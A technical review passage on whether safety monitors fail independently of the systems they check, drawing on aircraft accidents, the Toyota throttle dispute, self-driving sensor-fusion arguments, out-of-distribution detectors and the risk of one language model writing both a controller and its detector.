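Two aircraft incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss illustrate the limits of the result. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was generating correct commands for the pumps but could not send them. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored this unit unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby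 suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, but this rule made a separate alarm depend on the state of the system it was supposed to check.

In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument screens went blank. The plane was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor was designed to treat such rates as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. It triggered a reset that blanked the screens. The monitor did exactly what its specification required, so it could have been perfect by Littlewood and Rushby's definition.

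The A300 case matters most for AI systems. A program can perfectly apply a rule such as "after any contact, stay still for ten seconds", but its safety also depends on how well the contact sensor's signal matches what happened. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this match varies from one demand to another, so it has a failure rate and can't be classed simply as perfect or imperfect. The ordinary formula, with its unknown correlation, therefore applies again to the sensing. A neural network that looks for pedestrians is even further from qualifying as perfect, because it is certain to miss some.

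The multiplication also doesn't apply to false alarms, because the monitor can raise one by itself, whereas a missed hazard requires two failures. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection in the monitor may be enough for missed hazards, but that a monitor whose false alarms are dangerous might need closer to 1 in a million. Thorough testing of how often it raises false alarms could make a less strict figure acceptable. A rule that keeps a stationary car stationary can have a higher chance of imperfection than one that brakes hard on a motorway.

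### Can sensing systems be tested one at a time?

Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, has used a similar multiplication to argue that a self-driving car needs far less testing than one might expect. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. They argue that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines, so they aim for less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Confirming this directly would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving, which is as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

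Their alternative is to build three sensing systems with different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then overlooks a danger only if at least two of the three miss it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume "approximate independence" rather than full independence, meaning that the chance of any two systems missing the same danger is at most c times the product of their separate chances, where c is a fairly small number.

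If each system misses a danger with probability p per hour, any pair misses it together with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the chance of a majority miss is at most 3cp². False alarms add another 3cp² by the same reasoning, for a total of 6cp². If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, this comes to 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, just within the target. The developers therefore only need to show that each system fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, which takes on the order of 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹.

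The number of failure-free hours needed depends on the level of confidence required. Littlewood and colleagues calculated in a 2001 review that 99% confidence in an average of 100,000 hours between failures requires about 460,000 hours without a failure, which is still a tiny fraction of a billion hours.

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on the value of c. If c is 100 instead of 1, the bound rises to 60 times the target. When each detector has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a correlation of just 0.001 between their failures is enough to make c about 100, by the joint-failure formula.

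Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they argue that in such weather a camera will tend to miss real objects, while lidar mistakes reflections from particles in the air for objects. The calculation treats misses and false alarms separately, so this shared cause undermines the assumption less than it would if both sensors made the same kind of error. They add that the car will drive slowly when weather impairs its sensing, which would make an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous.

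These are good reasons to expect a low correlation in bad weather, provided that lidar doesn't also lose real objects in fog. They are less convincing for rare scenes, because sensors can fail at the same moment for different physical reasons. For example, a person might be lying on the road on a clear night, when the weather wouldn't prompt the car to slow down. The camera network may have been trained on few such images, the radar may discard a weak, stationary echo, and the lidar may pick up only a low shape that its software classifies as debris.

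Suppose a car meets a scene like this once in 10,000 hours, and each of the three systems has an independent 10% chance of missing the person. If the systems make no other mistakes, each one misses a danger once in 100,000 hours and passes its own test. But at least two of the three miss the person in 2.8% of these scenes, or about once in 360,000 hours. That is nearly 3,000 times the target rate, and c is about 10,000.

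Testing would probably not reveal the problem. In 100,000 hours of driving with all three systems running, the car would meet about ten such scenes, and there is a 75% chance that no two systems would miss the same scene. If the company tested each system on different recordings, no joint miss could appear. Showing from ordinary driving that c is small would take roughly as much data as the method was supposed to save.

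Developers could instead stage the difficult scene. A thousand trials with a dummy on a dark road would produce about 28 joint misses in this example, enough to show the dependence. But developers can only stage scenes that somebody has thought of. Mobileye's argument is a good reason to combine different sensors, and it shows how much testing combining them could save if c were small. But it is not evidence that c is small in the rare situations that matter most.

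### Training the controller can weaken its monitor

Even an accurate measurement of a monitor's coverage can go out of date, because coverage depends on which mistakes the monitored system makes, and more training changes those mistakes. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when the learned part of a self-driving car changes, the set of failures its safety subsystem has to handle changes too.

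Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested how much this can matter in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained one neural network to drive, saved it at five stages (C1 to C5), and used the same monitor throughout. The monitor was a conventional program that braked when the car came too close to an obstacle. By most standards it was well separated from the network, since it had its own lidar and used no machine learning.

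The researchers created 2,400 scenarios from 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each combination. In each scenario, they first let the controller drive alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the run with the monitor and enabled its emergency braking two seconds before the recorded crash. This let them count how many of the controller's crashes the monitor could prevent. The method also follows the advice of Ferreira and colleagues to evaluate a monitor inside the system it protects, since results from testing a component by itself tend to be too optimistic.

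The effect was clearest when they doubled the number of other vehicles:

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, version C5 of the controller crashed 26% less often than C2, but with it, C5 crashed 18% more often. The monitor improved every version, but it helped C2 more than C5 because C2's mistakes happened to be ones the monitor could correct.

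This has two causes. Most of the crashes that disappeared between C2 and C5 were ones the monitor would have prevented anyway, so its coverage fell without the car becoming less safe. Crashes that the monitor could not prevent also became slightly more frequent, rising from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre. Removing old mistakes cannot cause such an increase, so C5 must also have been crashing in new ways, or in situations that C2 seldom reached.

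A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with C2 and assumed that it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. That is 39% below the actual rate of 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together every time the controller changes, which is far more work than testing each once.

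Nobody knows how often this happens in real vehicles. The simulated car was very immature and, even at its best, crashed about once every two kilometres in heavy traffic. The results come from a single training run. C5 with the monitor was still safer than C1 with the monitor at every traffic level. The simulation left out accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not expect their numbers to carry over to real cars.

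No replication seems to have been published yet, either with a better-trained controller or with repeated training runs. But *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a theoretical parallel in conventional software, where debugging can make each version of a program more reliable while reducing the diversity between them. Testing tends to remove the faults that are easy to find, and the remaining faults may be the ones both versions share.

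## Can a detector recognise situations that were never in the training data?

A camera, a radar and a lidar could simultaneously miss a person lying on a dark road, and developers can only stage that scene if somebody has thought of it. Out-of-distribution detectors offer a way around this limit by estimating how much the current input differs from the training data, rather than looking for particular hazards. The car can then slow down or ask for help when the difference is large.

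Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same form, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes. The detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. The methods differ in where the score comes from, which determines whether the detector inherits the monitored network's blind spots.

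### Scores from inside the monitored network

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. An image classifier gives a number to every category it knows, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The detector raises an alarm if the highest percentage is too low.

However, the percentages only compare the known categories with each other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that can tell cats from dogs and is shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it a cat with high confidence. They tested 14 networks that had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar photos passed, on average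 more than 60% of unfamiliar ones passed too. Familiar photos that showed several objects tended to get low confidence, because more than one label was correct.

Other detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before the output. Let z be the list of features for a new image and μ the average list for one known category. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, and how they vary together. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance d, is then:

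d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, the distance d is the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average. The detector calculates the distance to every known category and raises an alarm if the smallest is too large. A cruder version, the box monitor, records the lowest and highest value of each feature during training and raises an alarm when a feature of a new image falls outside its range.

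Training does not push a network to learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task had never required separating dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. If we pick one dog image and one image of a familiar class at random, the dog is farther from the training data in feature space only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

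Detectors that use confidence or internal features are therefore dependent detectors. If a car's camera network turns a crouching person into features that resemble those of an empty road, their distance from the training data stays small and the detector raises no alarm.

An "anything else" category helps only if the developers can guess what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

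### Scores from a stream of inputs

A detector can avoid the monitored network by examining the images directly. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one that uses an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because it has practised on the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and makes larger errors on strange ones. The detector works in four steps:

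1. For each new camera image, the autoencoder produces several slightly different reconstructions. The squared difference between a reconstruction and the original is its nonconformity score.
2. The detector compares each score with those of calibration images, which the developers set aside beforehand. The p-value is the share of calibration images that scored at least as high, so a p-value of 0.05 means that only 5% of them were as strange.
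3. It combines the p-values p₁ to p_N into one number, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε. The quantity ε controls how heavily small p-values count, and integrating over all its values avoids having to choose one.
4. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero. After each image it adds M and subtracts a constant, δ, but never lets S fall below zero. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

With ten reconstructions, M is about 0.2 if all ten p-values are 0.5. If one of them drops to 0.05, M rises only to about 0.3, but if all ten are 0.05, it exceeds 2,000. Statisticians call M a martingale because, for inputs from the training distribution, its expected value stays at 1 however many p-values it combines.

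The running total, or cumulative sum, filters out brief oddities. With δ at 2 and the threshold at 10, an ordinary image with an M of 0.2 leaves S at zero. Images with an M of 6 each add 4, so three in a row cause an alarm. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) justifies the wait by arguing that a single example is not a robust signal. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that a small p-value can also come from a rare but legitimate example.

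This detector does not depend on the monitored network's features, but it adds up the error over the whole picture, so a small person in a large, ordinary street scene may hardly change the score. Autoencoders also reproduce fine detail poorly, which can raise the error even where the detail doesn't matter. Koutsoukos therefore suggests multiplying the error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the monitored network's output. That should reduce irrelevant alarms, but it makes the detector depend on the monitored network again. If the network ignored a crouching person, the map will give little weight to that part of the image.

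In one test, Koutsoukos used airport images from Boeing. The detector was trained on pictures of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown category. When an image with a person and a familiar image were picked at random, the detector gave the one with the person a higher score about 85% of the time. That is far better than chance, but it leaves many people undetected at any tolerable rate of false alarms.

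### Checks on operating conditions

The most direct approach is to check whether the system is working in the conditions its developers planned for, which engineers call its operational design domain. For an aircraft camera, these might include a range of altitudes, speeds and viewing angles. The monitor reads an altimeter or a satellite receiver and compares the values with fixed limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can verify and certify such rules much more easily than a learned detector.

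These checks come closest to independence, because neither the camera nor its network can corrupt an altitude reading. They also detect the least about the scene. For example, they would miss a person crouching in a city street at noon, in good weather, with the car driving at a normal speed, because these conditions are all within the limits.

### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

Out-of-distribution detection assumes that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting the network's errors, which is a safety monitor's job. An out-of-distribution detector rejects correct answers about unfamiliar images and misses errors on familiar ones.

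The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations is also vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photos, the network's accuracy fell by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still correct, so whether those photos count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice.

To measure the gap, the researchers worked out how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They could simulate one because they had added the unfamiliar images themselves. They combined each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Of the nine sets, three contained new categories, three had altered brightness, blur or pixel size, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. They ran every combination on two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

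New categories are the most favourable case for the detector, because the network has no correct label to choose and is always wrong. Even so, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests. With the other kinds of unfamiliar image, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because each test added a whole collection of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every image from a new category wrong. If half of all images come from new categories, a detector that recognises new categories perfectly catches 95% of the network's errors. If only 1 in 100 images does, it catches 17%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

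Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was to find unfamiliar images or the network's errors. They suggest fitting the monitor only on training images that the network gets right. This raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no additional false alarms.

#### The case for keeping it

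The brightened photos show that a model can make correct predictions outside its training set. Supporters of out-of-distribution detection usually start by claiming that it cannot, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* repeats this claim. A more cautious argument is that nobody has tested the network on such inputs, so there is no evidence that it will be right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes this argument in its guidance, which asks developers to monitor both operating limits and out-of-distribution inputs.

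Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, offer the most developed version of this defence. They keep out-of-distribution detection as a precaution but restrict it to the input, and leave other monitors that read the network to find errors. They tested this on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. When they added medium noise to the images, the network was wrong 60% of the time. A box monitor on its internal features caught only about 6% of these errors, because the noise disturbed the features too. A simple monitor that checked each image's brightness, colour saturation, contrast and number of edges caught all the errors.

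However, the monitor did so by rejecting every image. That is sensible if the camera has broken, but less so in the test with heavy artificial fog, where the monitor caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images that the network had got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The precaution is useful if the system can do something safe without its camera.

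### From the 2021 benchmark to 2026

Early results were discouraging. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets of altered or unfamiliar images and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random one. One monitor read the classifier's input, one its internal features and one its confidence. Performance also varied widely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the input monitor scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. The monitored network had only about 100,000 parameters, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

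Larger networks have improved detection, but only slowly. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier an unrealistic advantage by training it on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, the classifier scored more than 5 percentage points below perfect on the hardest comparison, and methods without that advantage did worse.

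In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained several monitors to predict when a camera network would miss an object, based on the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. On real driving images, two simple learned monitors did about as well as random numbers.

The 2026 runway tests look better at first. On ordinary images, without added noise or fog, the network was wrong about 20% of the time, and three monitors together caught about half of the errors. But a monitor that rejected 40% of images at random would also catch about 40% of the errors, so the number of rejected images matters. Both columns below follow from the figures that Dario and colleagues report:

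| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Network's internal features | 11% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% |

The two monitors that do not read the network were barely better than chance on these images. The one that does was nearly twice as good as chance, but it was also the only one that failed when noise disturbed the network. A monitor that depends on the network can therefore be more accurate in ordinary conditions but give less protection in bad ones. Dario and colleagues deliberately chose simple monitors, so better ones may exist, but they conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

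### A flight test over a landing site

Operating-condition monitors look more useful when a system is likely to leave the conditions it was built for. The German Aerospace Center tested this with a drone standing in for an air taxi. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a downward-facing camera and a network that checks its images for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft can abort the landing if anyone is there.

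The limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. The drone had to be between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 10 metres per second, keep the camera within 10 degrees of vertical and stay inside a set area. The monitor calculated the height from satellite positioning and a terrain map, not from the camera.

In October 2022 the team made twelve flights over an airfield at Cochstedt, using mannequins instead of people. Six of the flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The camera took 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

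| | All flights | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins detected (recall) | 51% | 87% |

The improvement is large and was measured on real flights, which is rare in this field. Its size depends partly on how the test was designed, because a team that broke the limits less often would have started from a better average. The result confirms that the limits were sensibly placed, but not that the monitor can recognise errors within them, where the network still missed 13% of the mannequins.

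On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Height, speed and angle were normal, so the limits on them could not reveal the fault. A second monitor measured the same four image properties as in the runway study. The number of edges fell sharply, while the other three properties hardly changed. Blurred images scored at most 0.01 and clear ones at least 0.1, so the scores separated them cleanly, but the researchers had chosen this fault themselves.

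Torens and colleagues ran the network and monitors on one onboard computer in the test, without independent hardware. The monitors marked the video for an operator on the ground but were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether the monitors could recognise bad conditions, not whether they could stop a landing.

### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if hazards were rare enough. Suppose that 1 decision in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a detector catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe decisions. In 10 million decisions, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazards but also raise 99,999 false alarms on the 9,999,900 safe decisions, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

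In general, if h is the share of decisions that are hazardous, c the detector's coverage and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = ch / (ch + f(1 − h))

Raising coverage, c, from 95% to 100% hardly helps, because still only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of unfamiliar images at a false alarm rate of 5%. If they performed the same on these hazards, at most about 1 alarm in 12,500 would be real.

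Benchmarks often test a detector by checking which of two images, one familiar and one unfamiliar, gets the higher score. The result is the same however rare unfamiliar images are in practice, so it can hide problems caused by their rarity. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a measure based on precision is more informative when unfamiliar images are rare.

Waiting for several strange images in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur only once in a million. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm on one will often cause it on the next. Waiting also leaves the car less time to brake.

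How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If a car makes one decision per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Nobody would accept emergency braking that often, though a slight reduction in speed might be tolerable. An air taxi can hover and look again or divert to another site, as Torens and colleagues suggest, but repeated false alarms could exhaust those options.

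### Too few hazards to measure coverage

This example assumed 95% coverage. To establish that figure for a real detector, its developers need hazards to test it on. If the detector catches 59 out of 59 independent hazards, they can claim at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If it misses one, they need to test it on more hazards. At 1 hazard in 100,000 decisions, they would have to search about 5.9 million decisions to find 59. Somebody would also have to identify the hazards by other means, because a person whom the network missed does not appear in its records. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, finding 59 examples would take about 5.9 million hours.

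Salvi and colleagues started with 10,000 driving images but ended up with only about a dozen hazardous cases on which to test monitors. They kept 2,626 images for testing, of which 87% fell within the chosen operating conditions, and the network missed a car directly ahead in about 0.5% of those. One monitor, itself a neural network, caught about 85% of these misses but raised false alarms on 77% of all images. The monitor the researchers propose raised false alarms on only 3% but caught none of the misses. With so few cases, neither detection rate is reliable. A monitor that catches 10 of 12 hazards could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

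Developers can stage hazards when a test set contains too few. However, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) points out that measuring a monitor on a test set assumes the data represent real operation, and that this assumption needs strong justification. Developers have no representative data for situations that nobody has foreseen.

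## What if the detector itself is built wrongly, and how is its independence checked?

A detector can also fail in a situation its designers foresaw, because it was built wrongly. Ordinary tests easily miss such mistakes. A detector rarely has a failure to detect, so a broken one looks just like a working one until the monitored system fails.

The emergency brake with its own radar should stop the car when the camera network misses a person. The table gives five mistakes that would defeat it.

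| Mistake | How the radar brake fails | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on the computer that fails | The driving computer freezes, and the brake software freezes with it | Halt the driving computer with an obstacle ahead |
| It needs the faulty program's cooperation | The brake requests a stop, but the driving software has to carry it out | Make the driving software ignore every message |
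| It shares a library or configuration file | Both programs read the same wrong mounting angle and place the person on the pavement | Put a wrong value in the file and check whether both go wrong |
| Its requirement is wrong | The specification tells the brake to ignore anything lower than 50 cm, including a person lying down | Stage the hazard itself, without relying on the specification |
| It loses its input silently | The radar cable comes loose, and the brake treats "no data" as "no obstacle" | Unplug the radar |

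A wrong requirement is the hardest of these to find because the brake passes every test that engineers derive from it. Strictly speaking, this is a functional insufficiency, since the brake works as specified. A silent loss of input is much easier to prevent. If the radar numbers its measurements, the brake can raise an alarm when the numbers stop increasing.

People can also switch off a working detector. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recalls that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed a braking system, but that Uber's system had replaced it. Uber's system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

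### Acting without the main program's help

Car electronics engineers have a standard protection against a detector that freezes or cannot work unaided. They use two processors, one to do the job and one to monitor the first. In an electronic throttle, the main processor reads the accelerator pedal and calculates how much air to let into the engine. The monitor checks that this command is plausible, given the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals. It also checks for a regular "heartbeat" signal that shows the main program is still running.

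Accepted practice requires the monitor to run on its own chip or other isolated hardware, so that a crash of the main program cannot stop it. The monitor must also be able to make the system safe by itself, whatever the main program does. A wire that resets the main processor and closes the throttle meets this requirement, but a message telling the main program to restart itself does not, because it relies on the program that has just malfunctioned. The main program must also be unable to block the reset, even if a defect causes it to interfere.

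Similarly, DO-178B, a 1992 aviation software standard, gives credit for a monitor only if the failure that causes the hazard does not also disable the monitor.

These rules ensure that the monitor can act, but it may still fail to detect the fault. If it gets the pedal position from the main program, it may compare a wrong command with an equally wrong reading. Some designs therefore have the second processor read the sensors directly.

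### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics. Some drivers later reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States for two mechanical defects, pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped the pedals. People still disagreed about whether the electronics could also be responsible.

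NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes how engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from drivers who had complained. The engineers identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could cause acceleration without leaving a fault code.

One required two faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a real press of the pedal. The pedal had two sensors so that the computer could compare them. In one pedal, the team found that a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal, had grown between the two sensors' outputs and partly connected them, which could make the car vulnerable to a specific second fault. However, the warranty records did not show the fault codes NASA would have expected if such connections were causing trouble in ordinary use.

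The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitor failed to detect. The software would have had to open the throttle by itself while still controlling fuel and ignition properly. The engineers looked for a path through the code that could do this and found none. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out this caution and announced that there was "no electronic-based cause".

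Barr, an expert witness against Toyota in *Bookout v. Toyota*, argued in the slides *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* that the car's software could malfunction undetected. Barr's team had access to the source code for about 18 months. The main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks. One of them, which Barr called Task X, turned the pedal position into a throttle command. Barr claimed that a single flipped bit in memory could stop this task while another task kept the throttle at the last command.

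According to Barr, each layer of protection had a gap:

- All five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described were inside Task X, so they stopped working when it did.
- A watchdog timer was supposed to restart the computer if the software stopped checking in. But a timer routine did the checking in, and it could continue after other tasks had died.
- The monitor chip had its own processor, but after Task X died it no longer had the information to work out what the driver wanted. Its remaining check required the driver to press or release the brake.

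Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog restarted the computer in only one case, and 15 of the deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

The brake check is the main point of disagreement. A 2016 critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, whose author had not seen the source code, describes how the check was meant to work. If Task X died and the driver then stepped on the brake, the monitor chip would detect the inconsistency within about 200 milliseconds and force the throttle to idle, then stall the engine about three seconds later. In testimony quoted by the magazine, Barr acknowledged that the check had worked in limited tests when the driver moved from the accelerator to the brake.

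His counterexample was a driver whose foot was already on the brake, even lightly, when the task died. In a vehicle test of this case, more than 30 seconds passed without any fail-safe acting, and the check acted only when the driver took the foot completely off the brake. Few people would do that in a car that was speeding up. Braking harder may not help, because pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up their power assistance. Koopman (2014) puts the average force then needed to hold the car at 175 pounds (about 780 newtons).

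The magazine's critic replied that the reliability of the brake check is irrelevant if the throttle was not open when Task X stopped running. This objection is reasonable, since people do not usually accelerate and brake at the same time. Barr answered that the same memory fault could also change the stored throttle command, because the software kept no second copy of it. That is possible, but one fault would have to both stop Task X and change the throttle command.

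Neither side proved what happened in the reported incidents. Barr conceded that he could not be certain which defect was responsible, and said that restarting the car erased the evidence. NASA's reassurance is also weaker than it appears. Barr reported that NASA had been told the main processor's memory could correct flipped bits, which was untrue for the 2005 Camry. He also reported that NASA never received the monitor chip's source code, and a Toyota engineer testified that the supplier did not give it to Toyota either. So although the monitor had its own hardware, neither Toyota nor NASA had reviewed the software meant to catch the main processor's mistakes.

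### How one faulty sensor unit pitched an airliner down

The Airbus A330 had much stronger protection. Each of its flight control computers had a command channel and a monitor channel with separate processors, memories and power supplies. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels from the same specification. Three separate units measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The computers push the nose down if this angle gets too large, because the wing could otherwise stall.

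On 7 October 2008 an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at a cruising altitude of 37,000 feet when one of the three units began sending false values. Two minutes later the computers abruptly pitched the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), records that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

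The weak point was how the computers processed the three readings:

1. They compared the readings 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median, the middle value, for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
3. If either of these strayed too far from the median, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
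4. They then took one new average without comparing the readings first, and without limiting how far the value could jump.

Unit 1 sent a false spike that lasted less than a second, too short for the computers to reject it, and then another that was still present when the 1.2 seconds ended. In Airbus's reconstruction, unit 1 then gave 50.6° and unit 2 gave 2.3°, which averaged about 26°. Two protective functions responded by adding 4° and 6° of nose-down elevator. For nearly two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

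Using the median throughout would have excluded the spike. The designers had avoided this because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the median wrong even though the sensor on the left was correct. The design they chose guarded against this shared error but left the system vulnerable to a single faulty unit.

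The monitor channel could not detect the mistake because it performed the same calculation. Its output eventually differed from the command channel's, but only because the two sampled the readings at slightly different times, and the aircraft was already pitching down by then. Control passed to another computer with the same algorithm, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first time. Separate programming teams can protect against coding mistakes, but both Airbus teams had correctly implemented a specification with a gap in it.

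The faulty unit's self-tests did not detect the problem either. The unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another and sent the result to the flight computers as valid data. The investigators could not establish why it did this. The ATSB notes that no self-test was designed to detect this type of error in the air data.

Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had missed the gap in the algorithm. The gap caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, within the limit of one per 10 million hours for a hazard of this severity. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that, according to ATSB (2011), false data from any one of the three units cannot affect it.

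### When one AI model writes both programs

A company can now ask the same language model to write both a control program and its detector. Any model that faithfully followed the Airbus specification would reproduce its gap in both programs. A single model may also make the same coding mistake in both, such as a wrong assumption about rounding. Running the two programs on separate computers would not help with either problem.

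Using different models to write the main program and the detector should reduce the failures they share, but may not eliminate them. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between language models' errors, though they did not measure bugs in safety software. If the same correlation held for the two programs, and each failed on 1 demand in 1,000, the detector would miss about a quarter of the main program's failures. Two programs written by the same model could share more failures.

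Researchers could adapt Knight and Leveson's experiment to test whether AI-written programs fail independently. They could have several models each write many versions from one specification, run every version on the same million cases, and compare how often versions from the same model fail together with how often versions from different models do. To test for misunderstandings of the task as well, they would need to include some requirements with gaps and check the answers against the real hazard instead of the written specification. A developer without such evidence has little basis for treating a second AI-written program as independent.

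### How engineers look for dependence

In a dependent failure analysis, engineers list what a control program and its detector share, including the specification, power, clocks, sensors, data files, libraries and suppliers. For each item, they ask what would happen to both programs if it failed or was wrong, and what would prevent this.

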